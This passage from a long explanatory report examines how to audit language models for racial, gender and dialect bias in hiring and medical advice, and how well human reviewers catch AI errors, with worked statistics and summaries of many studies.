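Here the statistic is (15 − 1)² ÷ 45 = 4.4. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so by the usual standard this gap is statistically significant. If the tool were more erratic, with *b* = 115 and *c* = 100, the gap would still be 1.5 points, but the statistic would fall to 14² ÷ 215 = 0.9, too low to be good evidence of bias.

In the real audit, GPT-3.5 Turbo had *b* = 953 and *c* = 443. The gap is 510 ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points, and the statistic is about 186, so chance is not a credible explanation. Each advertisement appeared in four pairs, so the pairs are not fully independent, but Gao and colleagues reached the same conclusions after allowing for this.

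An audit that makes many comparisons needs a stricter threshold for statistical significance. If an audit makes 36 comparisons at the 5% level, about two would look significant even if the system had no bias. Researchers therefore correct for the number of comparisons, and they say a difference "survives correction" if it is still significant afterward.

Auditors also need to know how often a system changes its answer when its input stays the same. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a test by Bellibatlu and colleagues in which a clinical LLM agent chose a different action in 8.7% of repeated runs of the same prompt. If changing the patient's sex altered 10% of that agent's decisions, most of those changes could be random variation.

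### The impact ratio

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. US guidance treats a value below 0.8 as a warning sign:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group

In the invented audit, the ratio is 41.5 ÷ 43.0 = 0.97. A much more selective tool might call back 4.5% of white-named candidates and 3% of Black-named ones. The gap would still be 1.5 points, but the ratio would be 0.67, meaning Black-named candidates would be a third less likely to be called back than white-named ones. Both measures are therefore worth reporting.

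The ratio does not require matched pairs, so an employer can calculate it from real applicants. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) did so with about 10,000 real combinations of candidate and job from 2023–2024. Software first removed names and other personal details. GPT-4o then gave a passing score to 76.6% of Asian candidates and 59.3% of Native American ones, a ratio of 0.77. The lowest racial ratios of the other LLMs ranged from 0.64 to 0.81. The researchers work for Eightfold, whose own hiring model scored 0.96 in the same test, so they had an interest in the comparison.

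Since the models saw no names, the differences must come from the rest of the résumé. They could reflect biased treatment of certain schools or phrases, or real differences in relevant experience, and an impact ratio cannot separate the two. A paired audit that changes only the name would not detect these differences. Small groups also make the ratio imprecise. The margin of error for GPT-4o's ratio of 0.77 runs from 0.70 to 0.85, so the true value could be on either side of the warning line. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the impact ratio was also too imprecise to support strong conclusions in an audit of 11 LLMs by Prasanna Tambe and colleagues, but a paired test found that the models rated women and minorities slightly higher than white men.

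### Résumé audits from 2024 to 2026

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Wilson and Caliskan tested three embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar two texts are. They added 120 names to more than 500 résumés and selected the résumés most similar to each job description. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests and female names in 11.1%. In some comparisons, Black men were at a disadvantage in every test.

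These percentages count statistical tests, so 85.1% does not indicate how large the advantage was. The race favoured in most tests could also switch when Wilson and Caliskan changed how they matched names by frequency. The study is now mainly of historical interest. All three models derive from Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, and none was used to answer a hiring manager's question.

The audit by Gao and colleagues covers models released from May 2023 to April 2026. The table shows half of them. A positive gap means the model favoured white or male names, and brackets mark gaps that are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

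| Model and release | Callback rate | Race gap (points) | Only white name succeeds | Only Black name succeeds | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | 953 | 443 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, 2024 | 25% | (−0.35) | 1,099 | 1,183 | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | 381 | 527 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −0.84 |
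| GPT-oss-120b, 2025 | 13% | (−0.16) | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.68 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 2026 | 78% | (−0.14) | 871 | 904 | (+0.11) |
| GLM-5.1, 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | 511 | 895 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo is the only one of the 14 models that favours white names. Of the 13 later models, seven clearly favour Black names and four show no gap. The other two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, slightly favour Black names, but their gaps are not statistically significant after correction. The results for gender are similar, although the largest gap in the study is Claude 3 Haiku's 5.8 points in favour of women.

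Gao and colleagues interpret this as a reversal between generations and attribute it to changes in post-training. That may be right, but their only evidence about the earlier generation comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the one 2023 model in their panel. An and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, asking for a score out of 100 instead of the yes or no that Gao and colleagues asked for, and found that it favoured women. Compared with white men, white women scored 0.2 points higher on average and Black men 0.3 points lower. With a pass mark of 80, these differences would raise white women's chances of advancing by 1.4 percentage points and lower Black men's by the same amount. An average across all Black candidates would have hidden the penalty for Black men, because Black women scored highest of all.

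Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested newer and larger models: Kimi K3, Qwen3.5-397B, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The models judged applications for jobs, loans and emergency care that differed only in the name. They rated applications from 1 to 5, accepted or refused them, or ranked four at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, applications with Black names were rated 0.05 points higher than those with white names, a difference too small to be significant.

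A null result could mean that the test missed a real difference, so the researchers also planted artificial disparities in their data. The analysis recovered large disparities well but was unreliable for the smallest. The hiring data were precise enough to rule out a ranking penalty for Black names as large as the biggest one in an earlier study of charitable aid, but the lending and triage data were not. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a small pilot that examines what LLM agents do with such applications, found differences in four of 34 comparisons after statistical correction. Overall, the most recent models tested show no racial gap large enough to detect in short hiring tests that vary only the name.

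### How human employers compare

The fairest comparison is with employers who received the same kind of application. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest US companies. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days, and distinctively Black names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. The design differs slightly from a strict paired audit. As *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023) explains, each job received pairs of applications with one Black and one white name, but the researchers assigned education and work history at random, so the two applications were comparable only on average.

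Gao and colleagues cite a human gap of 1.6 points from this experiment and conclude that GPT-3.5 Turbo's was larger. But GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap is practically equal to the headline human figure of 2.1 points. The impact ratios, calculated here from the published rates, differ considerably because GPT-3.5 Turbo called back almost everyone. The table also includes Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 experiment in Boston and Chicago, in which white names received 50% more callbacks.

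| Who screened the applications | Gap favouring white names | Impact ratio for Black names |
|---|---|---|
| Employers in Boston and Chicago (2004) | 3.2 points | 0.67 |
| 108 large US employers (2022) | 2.1 points | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.1 points | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | none detected | 1.00 |

On this measure, a recent model does better than the average large employer. But discrimination varies widely between companies. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and Kline and colleagues identified, with high confidence, 23 companies that discriminated. Switching to a neutral model could reduce discrimination at a company with a large gap but would not at a company without one.

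The employers showed no gender gap on average, but some favoured men and others favoured women. A woman whom one employer overlooks can apply to another that treats her better. If all the employers screened applicants with the same model, even a small bias would affect her everywhere she applied.

### What these audits miss

Realistic instructions can bring out bias that short prompts do not. Karvonen and Marks gave models real résumés with changed names and instructed the models not to discriminate. The models showed almost no bias in a plain version of the task. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash invited Black candidates to interview 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white candidates with the same résumé. Gao and colleagues measured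 a gap of only 0.4 points in the same direction for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The gap disappeared when the models had to reason in writing before deciding, and returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. It reached 12 points across all the settings and always favoured Black and female candidates. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, but none of its explanations mentioned race or gender, so an employer who read them would not have noticed the bias. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, so their null result does not show how newer models behave with a real company's instructions.

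A model can also favour a group in one decision and disadvantage it in another. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés in male and female versions. Every model estimated salaries 1% to 3% higher for the male versions. GPT-4o-mini estimated $899 more for men, although it called women back more often in the audit by Gao and colleagues. Some of the salary gap came from descriptions the researchers had added, such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women. When both versions used the same description, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

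Group averages also hide inconsistent decisions about individual candidates. GPT-oss-120b has no racial gap in the table above, yet it gave the two candidates in a pair different decisions 2,803 times. It called back only 13% of candidates, so these cases affected a large share of its callbacks. More than four in ten candidates called back with a white name would have been rejected with the Black name, and the reverse was equally common. Some of these differences may be noise that would appear even if the name stayed the same, but the affected candidates would still lose an interview for no good reason.

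Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, found such instability in nearly a million résumé summaries by four models, including GPT-4o-mini. Each summary had three factual sentences and one that assessed how well the candidate fitted the job. The candidate's name barely affected the factual sentences but sometimes changed the assessment. When Llama 3.1 8B assessed the same application for a chief executive job, it wrote of "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and of "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability" under a Black man's name.

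Two LLMs then scored the candidates. When these judges read the original résumés, some groups scored consistently higher than others. When they read only the assessment sentence, this pattern largely disappeared, but individual scores varied more. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, changing the name moved a candidate across a pass mark of 6 out of 10 in 5.6% of comparisons using the original résumés and 8.8% using only the assessment sentence. With Gemma as judge, the figure rose from 2.9% to 10.2%. With complete summaries, it was 4.4% for either judge, so including the facts removed much of the instability.

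Between 72% and 88% of the strongly affected cases also changed a lot when the researchers reran the model with the same name, so the name mainly affected cases that were already unstable. An employer can find many of these cases by running each file twice, without knowing anyone's race.

A system may also look unbiased because it cannot tell suitable candidates from unsuitable ones. In 2025, Webster tested the free versions of eight AI products on résumés that matched a job and résumés that did not. For a human-resources post, a fast version of ChatGPT gave the suitable candidate 83 out of 100, a call-centre manager 61 and a finance manager 24. A fast version of Grok gave them 92, 92 and 89. When Webster filled a waiter's résumé with financial jargon, Grok also rated it far higher for a finance director's job. A system that gives everyone about 90 will pass most tests of equal treatment,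 so an audit should include unsuitable candidates. The study is small, with a handful of résumés and a single author.

Models often recognise audits, too. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications under different names and later asked about the task's purpose, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They always ranked the four equally, but they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the ties are not evidence of a hidden preference. Mixing applications of different quality made the test much harder to recognise. In those mixed lists, the candidate listed first gained about a tenth of a place in the ranking, at least as much as any effect of race or gender. Auditors who do not vary the order could mistake this advantage for bias.

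### Dialect

A transcript or personal statement can reveal a person's background even if it doesn't include their name. In African American English, "he be working late" means he usually works late. A model can misread the grammar, or it can interpret the sentence correctly and still rate the speaker less favourably.

Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found the second problem in models of that time. As Keita and colleagues recount, the models suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of African American English, and instructions to be fair hid the bias only on the surface. These results may differ from the name audits because developers train models to be careful when a prompt states someone's race, and a dialect does not trigger the same care.

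*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares several ways of signalling the same group, including names, explicit labels and dialect. Changing the type of signal for one group altered responses more than changing the group under one type of signal, and responses to dialect differed most from responses to the other signals. Finding no bias in a test that uses names is therefore weak evidence that a system responds to dialect without bias. Dialect also carries information about class, region and formality as well as race, so some of the differences may not be racial bias.

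There is little evidence on recent models. Vohra and Ravikiran list dialect among the signals their conclusions may not cover. An office that summarises interviews should therefore run its own paired test, with the same facts in two dialects, and have speakers of both confirm that the two versions mean the same thing.

### Patients' race, sex and circumstances

A patient's age, sex or homelessness can change what medical care is appropriate, so an audit has to separate justified differences in treatment from unjustified ones.

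UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* introduces an April 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper by Mahmud Omar and colleagues that measured bias in LLMs' medical recommendations. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, they gave nine LLMs 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical facts but different social descriptions, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental-health assessments more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. Some LGBTQIA+ groups received mental-health recommendations about six to seven times as often as other patients. Patients with high incomes were more likely to be offered advanced scans. Neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines justified these differences, which remained after statistical correction. More care is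 not always better, since an unnecessary invasive procedure can injure a patient.

In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated their earlier test on a newer model, GPT-5, using 500 emergency cases. They found that GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4o and seemed worse on several measures. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5, but the result is a reason not to assume that each new model will be less biased than the last.

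Young and Matthews reached a different result for pain treatment, where human bias is well documented. They cite a study of emergency departments in which 45% of women received an opioid, a strong painkiller, compared with 56% of men with similar pain scores. In another study, half of a sample of white medical students and junior doctors wrongly believed that Black and white bodies differ in certain ways, and these participants rated a Black patient's pain lower.

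In the study's main test, 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were run in 24 configurations. Each model assessed 56 pain cases for patients of four races and two sexes, with the patient's identity either stated or signalled by a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The differences in estimated pain were all smaller than one point on a ten-point scale, and almost all were below a quarter of a point for the 50 cases written by clinicians. The results for opioids were less precise because they came from a smaller test of four models. That test could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points, so the study does not prove that opioid decisions are free of bias.

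These findings can be partly reconciled, because Young and Matthews varied only race and sex, while some of the largest effects in the *Nature Medicine* study concerned sexual orientation, gender identity and income. Young and Matthews also cite a triage audit in which homelessness, psychiatric history and substance use harmfully changed patients' priority but race, language and insurance did not. Developers may have corrected the biases that researchers test most often and left others in place. A hospital should therefore include social circumstances in its own audit, even if a model has passed tests for race and sex.

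It should also test the exact configuration it plans to use. In the pain study, the share of responses that gave the same white male patient the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% between configurations. Differences in software and prompt format may explain part of this variation, but the range is much larger than any difference the researchers found between patients.

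## What happens when a person reviews the output

The usual safeguard against wrong and biased outputs is a person who checks them before anyone acts on them, and many laws and policies now require one. Rosa Lima's caseworker had this role but missed a false walking distance, although the doctor's letter that contradicted it was two clicks away. How well a reviewer protects people depends on how many wrong outputs they correct and how many right ones they make wrong.

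### The error rate after review

Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right outputs that the reviewer spoils. The share of cases that are wrong after review is

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term counts the errors the reviewer misses, and the second counts those the reviewer adds.

Suppose a tool gets 8% of files wrong, and a reviewer corrects 42% of these errors but spoils 1% of the right outputs. The final error rate is 0.08 × 0.58 + 0.92 × 0.01 = 0.0556, or about 5.6%. In 1,000 files, the tool makes 80 errors. The reviewer corrects about 34 of them and adds about 9, which leaves roughly 56. Review therefore cuts the number of errors by about 30%. That is useful, but a manager who expects review to catch nearly every error will greatly overestimate its effect.

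Review lowers the error rate only if *e* is greater than *f* ÷ (*d* + *f*), which is 2.3% here. If the developer improves the tool until it gets only 2% of files wrong, the same reviewer will raise the error rate to 2.1%. *d* and *f* would probably change too, because people may pay less attention when errors are rare. The formula also counts all errors equally, so a reviewer who catches the few dangerous ones may be valuable even if the total hardly falls.

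An office also needs to know the error rate of the same officials working without the tool. Officials who review the tool's output can make fewer errors than the tool does alone, but still more than they would make without it.

### Biased hiring recommendations

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people correct a biased hiring tool. They recruited US adults online to screen candidates for 16 jobs and analysed the choices of 528 participants. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were suitable and had work histories of similar quality. Two of these were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the version. The fifth candidate clearly lacked the qualifications. Anyone who avoided the fifth candidate therefore had to choose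 two people from one group and one from the other.

Participants saw no recommendations in the first round. In later rounds they saw recommendations that the researchers had simulated but presented as coming from an AI system. The table gives the estimated probability that a participant chose more white candidates than others.

| Recommendations | High-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
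| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favouring white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favouring other candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only other candidates | 9% | 14% |

Participants followed the simulated tool's most extreme recommendations up to about 90% of the time, in whichever direction the tool was biased. When the bias was moderate, participants favoured each group about as often as the tool did.

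Participants with a low opinion of the tool were still influenced by its biased recommendations. Among those who rated the recommendations as poor, the probability of favouring white candidates for high-paid jobs fell by about 45 percentage points when the tool recommended only non-white candidates. Those who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only 4 points on average when the bias matched racial stereotypes, but by 49 points when it contradicted them, which may mean that people notice only the kind of bias they expect.

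However, participants had little reason to reject the tool's suggestions. The suitable candidates were about equally good, so following the tool did not lower the quality of the shortlist, and each person saw the severe bias only once. Reviewing cases one at a time is a poor way to detect bias, because a recruiter who sees two white names recommended for one job cannot tell that the tool does this for every job.

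Participants most often reported a small amount of experience hiring or managing employees (39%). The researchers had to discard about a third of the rounds, partly because of a mistake in the recommendations they displayed. They based the moderate bias on the bias in older embedding models that Wilson and Caliskan had audited, and invented the severe bias. Since recent models show little racial bias in simple name tests, the experiment is better evidence of how bias would pass from a system to its reviewers than of how often this happens.

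### Doctors given flawed advice

Training does not prevent people from following wrong advice either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a study of 44 physicians recruited in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do and how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. About 70% of both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

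| Measure | Sound advice | Flawed advice | Raw difference | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points |

The adjusted differences come from a statistical model that allows for other influences on the scores, so they do not equal one average minus the other. The range of uncertainty for the reasoning score is 8.3 to 19.7 points.

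These figures are averages over all six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases without errors, its first choice was right about 62% of the time on the three with errors. That would mean the physicians ignored or rejected much of the bad advice, but far from all of it.

Both groups had access to ChatGPT, so part of the difference may be due to the loss of good advice rather than the harm done by bad advice. A third group working without ChatGPT would have separated the two effects. Sánchez (2026) adds in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that the trial had no untrained group. The trial therefore shows that the course did not prevent the problem, but it cannot show whether the course reduced it.

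Experienced reviewers are somewhat better at catching a system's mistakes. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%. These figures show how easily experts can be misled, but not how often it happens in a clinic, because real products are wrong much less often.

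*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias can lead people to follow incorrect advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem that the tool did not flag (an error of omission). Sánchez reports an example of errors of omission from a small eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. The readers' median detection rate for cancers that the AI had missed was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

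In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. A fair evaluation of an AI summary should therefore include a comparison with the colleague's note or manual that officials would otherwise trust.

### When members of the public use the model

Patients who consult a chatbot give it the information it uses and judge its answer, usually without medical training. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios, imagined being the patient, and said what kind of care they needed and which conditions might explain the symptoms. The five choices of care ranged from self-care at home to calling an ambulance.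 The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use, which was mostly internet search.

When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as these participants and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

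The transcripts show where the models' advantage disappeared.

| Stage | At least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 91–99% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 66–73% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% |

The first loss happened because participants did not tell the models enough. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 opened with incomplete information, and the missing details came up later in only seven of those. Ranji notes that learning to diagnose from incomplete accounts is a central part of clinical training. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

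The second loss happened after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions that participants then listed, 39% were correct, little better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. The scoring may exaggerate this loss, because one match was enough for a list to count as correct. This favors a model that gives a long list over participants, who listed only 1.33 conditions on average.

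Developers have since replaced these models, and newer ones may ask better questions, but better test scores alone would not prove that they do. Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with an LLM playing the patient. These simulated patients chose the right care in 57% of cases and named a relevant condition in 61%, but their results poorly predicted those of real people. Developers therefore have to test a newer model with members of the public to learn how well it works for them.

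Doctors can also fail to benefit from a model that outperforms them. Sánchez cites a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked on complex cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that some physicians wrote poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but they did not test either explanation.

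### A trial that found no copying

A large trial in two hospitals in western China had more favourable results. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use a chatbot alone before seeing a specialist, to use it with a helper, or to go straight to the appointment. The chatbot ran on an OpenAI model that the paper calls GPT-4.0 mini. It asked patients about their history and wrote a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who had used the chatbot alone and 4.4 minutes for those who had not. Doctors spent about 15 seconds reading each report.

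The hospitals showed the report on the patient's phone so that doctors could not paste its text into their own records. To check for copying, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish doctors' notes on patients in the chatbot group from notes on other patients. It did no better than chance. The number of diagnoses, tests or treatments that doctors recorded also did not differ significantly between the two groups.

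This is good evidence that the reports did not take over the doctors' notes. It is weaker evidence about whether the doctors would have caught a mistake, because the researchers planted none and a bulk comparison of notes can miss a single wrong diagnosis. When the doctor had written a note on the point, the report and the note agreed more than nine times in ten. This could be because the chatbot was accurate or because the doctors went along with it. Of the 72 doctors who found the chatbot useful for their decisions, 63 named its diagnostic suggestions as a valuable feature, so the chatbot probably had some influence.

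### Why reviewers miss errors

The simplest reason is lack of time. Offices often buy a language system to save time, and a thorough check would use up much of what they save. Lima's caseworker had twenty-five claims to clear that day. Clinicians in Kenya who use an AI assistant and officials who check asylum summaries also have to fit the checking into a working day.

Fluent writing may make people more likely to accept wrong output. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that well-written explanations make an LLM's advice more credible, and one participant in the study by Bean and colleagues explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Sánchez considers this effect plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

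The effort of checking probably matters more. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Sánchez suggests that AI helps in such tasks because it points to a spot on an image that a radiologist can quickly inspect. Checking a proposed diagnosis, by contrast, takes much the same reasoning as making one. This explanation is untested, but it fits language systems well. An official can open the doctor's letter and check the 500-metre figure in a minute, but has to read all forty pages to check for omissions.

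Reviewers may not realise how little they are checking. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 US recruiting professionals in late 2025. Most were confident that they made the hiring decisions themselves, yet many used AI to write job requirements, interview questions and scoring guides, and to summarise interviews. One sent candidates approved by a screening bot to interviews "almost blindly" and still felt in control. Another said that colleagues very rarely went back to the transcripts behind the summaries. The paper calls AI an "invisible architect" because it shapes recruiters' criteria and information before they make any decision.

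Some recruiters had little say in whether to use these tools because their employers had made AI use a company goal. Many also distrusted résumés that looked too polished and relied instead on gut feeling and "culture fit", which can introduce other biases. The sample is small, and interviews cannot measure how many of the AI's outputs were wrong. But the interviews suggest that an employer should not treat a reviewer's sense of control as evidence that the review works.

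Responsibility can also be spread so widely that nobody takes it. The caseworker may assume that the developer tested the tool, while the developer assumes that the caseworker will check its output. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, gives the example of Detroit police arresting the wrong man because of a faulty facial-recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it, and the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation". The chief and the companies had more control over the system than the officers did, and the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

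Reviewers may also lose the skills they need to spot errors. Surati and colleagues heard about this risk mainly for junior recruiters. Sánchez cites a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. When working without AI, these doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced an AI tool and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods without a control group, so other changes could explain the drop.

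### Designs that may help

The most promising change is to ask people for their own decision before they see the system's. *Trusting the Tool* and Green both cite experiments in which this reduced over-reliance or improved results. This helps because a person who has already reached a conclusion can compare it with the output and will notice a disagreement. Sánchez recommends that doctors list possible diagnoses before consulting an AI system but found no study of how this affects their accuracy.

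Deciding first has two drawbacks. People may cling to their first answer and reject good advice, which would raise *f* as well as *d*. It also takes as long as doing the task without the tool. This may be acceptable for a recommendation, but an official who reads the whole file first no longer needs a summary. A quicker option is to read only the most important document first. If Lima's caseworker had opened the doctor's letter and written down "50 metres" before reading the summary, the error would have been obvious.

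Explanations can help or mislead reviewers. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. *Trusting the Tool* summarises more recent work, which finds that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. For a summary, the most useful explanation is therefore probably a link from each statement to its source sentence. These links would expose the false figure of 500 metres but not an omission, because a missing fact has no link.

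Warnings and training seem to have limited effects. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted even after people received training and explicit instructions to verify the output. In the hiring experiment, participants who took a test of unconscious racial associations before screening the résumés chose about 13% more candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes. However, none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, and participants' test scores did not predict their choices.

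Since no design works reliably everywhere, an office should measure its own reviewers. It can plant known errors among ordinary outputs, as Qazi and colleagues did, provided that someone removes them before they affect anyone. The share of planted errors that reviewers correct gives *d*, and the share of known correct outputs that they change for the worse gives *f*. The rate at which reviewers overrule the system is easier to collect but hard to interpret. As Sánchez points out, a rate near zero can mean that reviewers accept everything or that the system is accurate.

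### Green's case against oversight rules

Green objects to more than the weaknesses of individual reviewers. Green surveyed 41 laws, policies and guidance documents on government algorithms and found three approaches. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, some say officials must keep their discretion, and some demand "meaningful" human involvement.

Green argues that none of these three approaches reliably protects people. An agency can satisfy the first by having someone approve every output without looking at it. Under the second, officials often use their discretion badly. For example, US judges have frequently detained defendants whose risk scores favoured release, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. The third relies on explanations and on instructions to consider all the evidence, both of which have performed poorly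 in experiments.

Green argues that an oversight rule can therefore do harm by making a flawed tool seem safe. An agency can praise the tool's accuracy to justify adopting it, then point to the human reviewer when someone complains. Austria's public employment service, for instance, said an algorithm for assessing job seekers was objective and precise, but called it merely a "second opinion" when critics objected.

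Green also sees a contradiction in a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court let judges consider a defendant's risk score, but upheld the sentence in question because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green asks why anyone should use a score that must not change any decision. This is a good objection to a score that is supposed to improve decisions, but a weaker one to a summary, which can be useful because it saves time even if it changes no decisions.

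Green would require an agency to justify a tool in writing before using it, with evidence that the tool improves decisions and that the planned human review works. The agency would then have to let the public examine and approve the justification. Green does not want to remove human reviewers, nor do Wilson and colleagues, who value people's flexibility and accountability.

One reply, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), accepts much of the evidence but draws a different conclusion. It describes the research as mixed and argues that, because laws demand effective oversight, researchers should work out what makes it effective. Some of Green's own sources support this view. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for example, child-welfare staff overruled many of a screening tool's errors. Green's evidence also predates today's language systems and largely concerns risk scores,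 which give a reviewer little to check, whereas an official can compare a language system's summary with the file. Even so, the newer experiments with LLMs are too discouraging for an agency to assume that its reviewers will catch most errors.

A second reply is that imperfect review can still be worthwhile. A reviewer who cuts the error rate from 8% to 5.6% spares 24 people in every thousand a wrong decision. The danger Green describes arises when an agency approves a tool on the assumption that the final rate will be close to zero. Measuring *d* and *f* in advance would largely remove that danger, and is a modest requirement for an agency that relies on human review to justify the tool.

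Green argues that even excellent review would not justify some tools, and could make them harder to oppose. The main example is police facial recognition, which critics oppose for the surveillance itself as well as for its errors. This is a reason to decide first whether a tool's purpose is acceptable. The argument is weaker against a tool that summarises benefit files, where most of the concern is about mistakes.

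The requirement for public approval is harder to assess. An agency could less easily hide a bad tool, but good tools would be delayed while overworked officials continued to make their own errors. Green replies that an agency that rejects a tool can still reform its work in other ways, and would apply the requirement only to high-stakes uses.

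## When a decision rests on bad reasons

Error rates count wrong outcomes, but a decision can also reach the right outcome for a bad reason. Suppose the payment that Rosa Lima applied for requires two years' residence, and she has lived in the country for only 18 months. Refusing her is then correct, but the office refused her because of the false 500 metres in the summary. Conversely, if the doctor had mistyped the figure as 500 and a careful caseworker had relied on the letter, the refusal could be wrong even though the caseworker had decided properly on the evidence available.

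| | Good reasons | Bad reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **Right outcome** | The office refuses Lima because she lacks two years' residence | The office refuses her over an invented 500 metres, but she also lacks the residence |
| **Wrong outcome** | The office refuses her because her doctor's letter mistakenly gives 500 metres | The office refuses her over an invented 500 metres, and she meets every condition |

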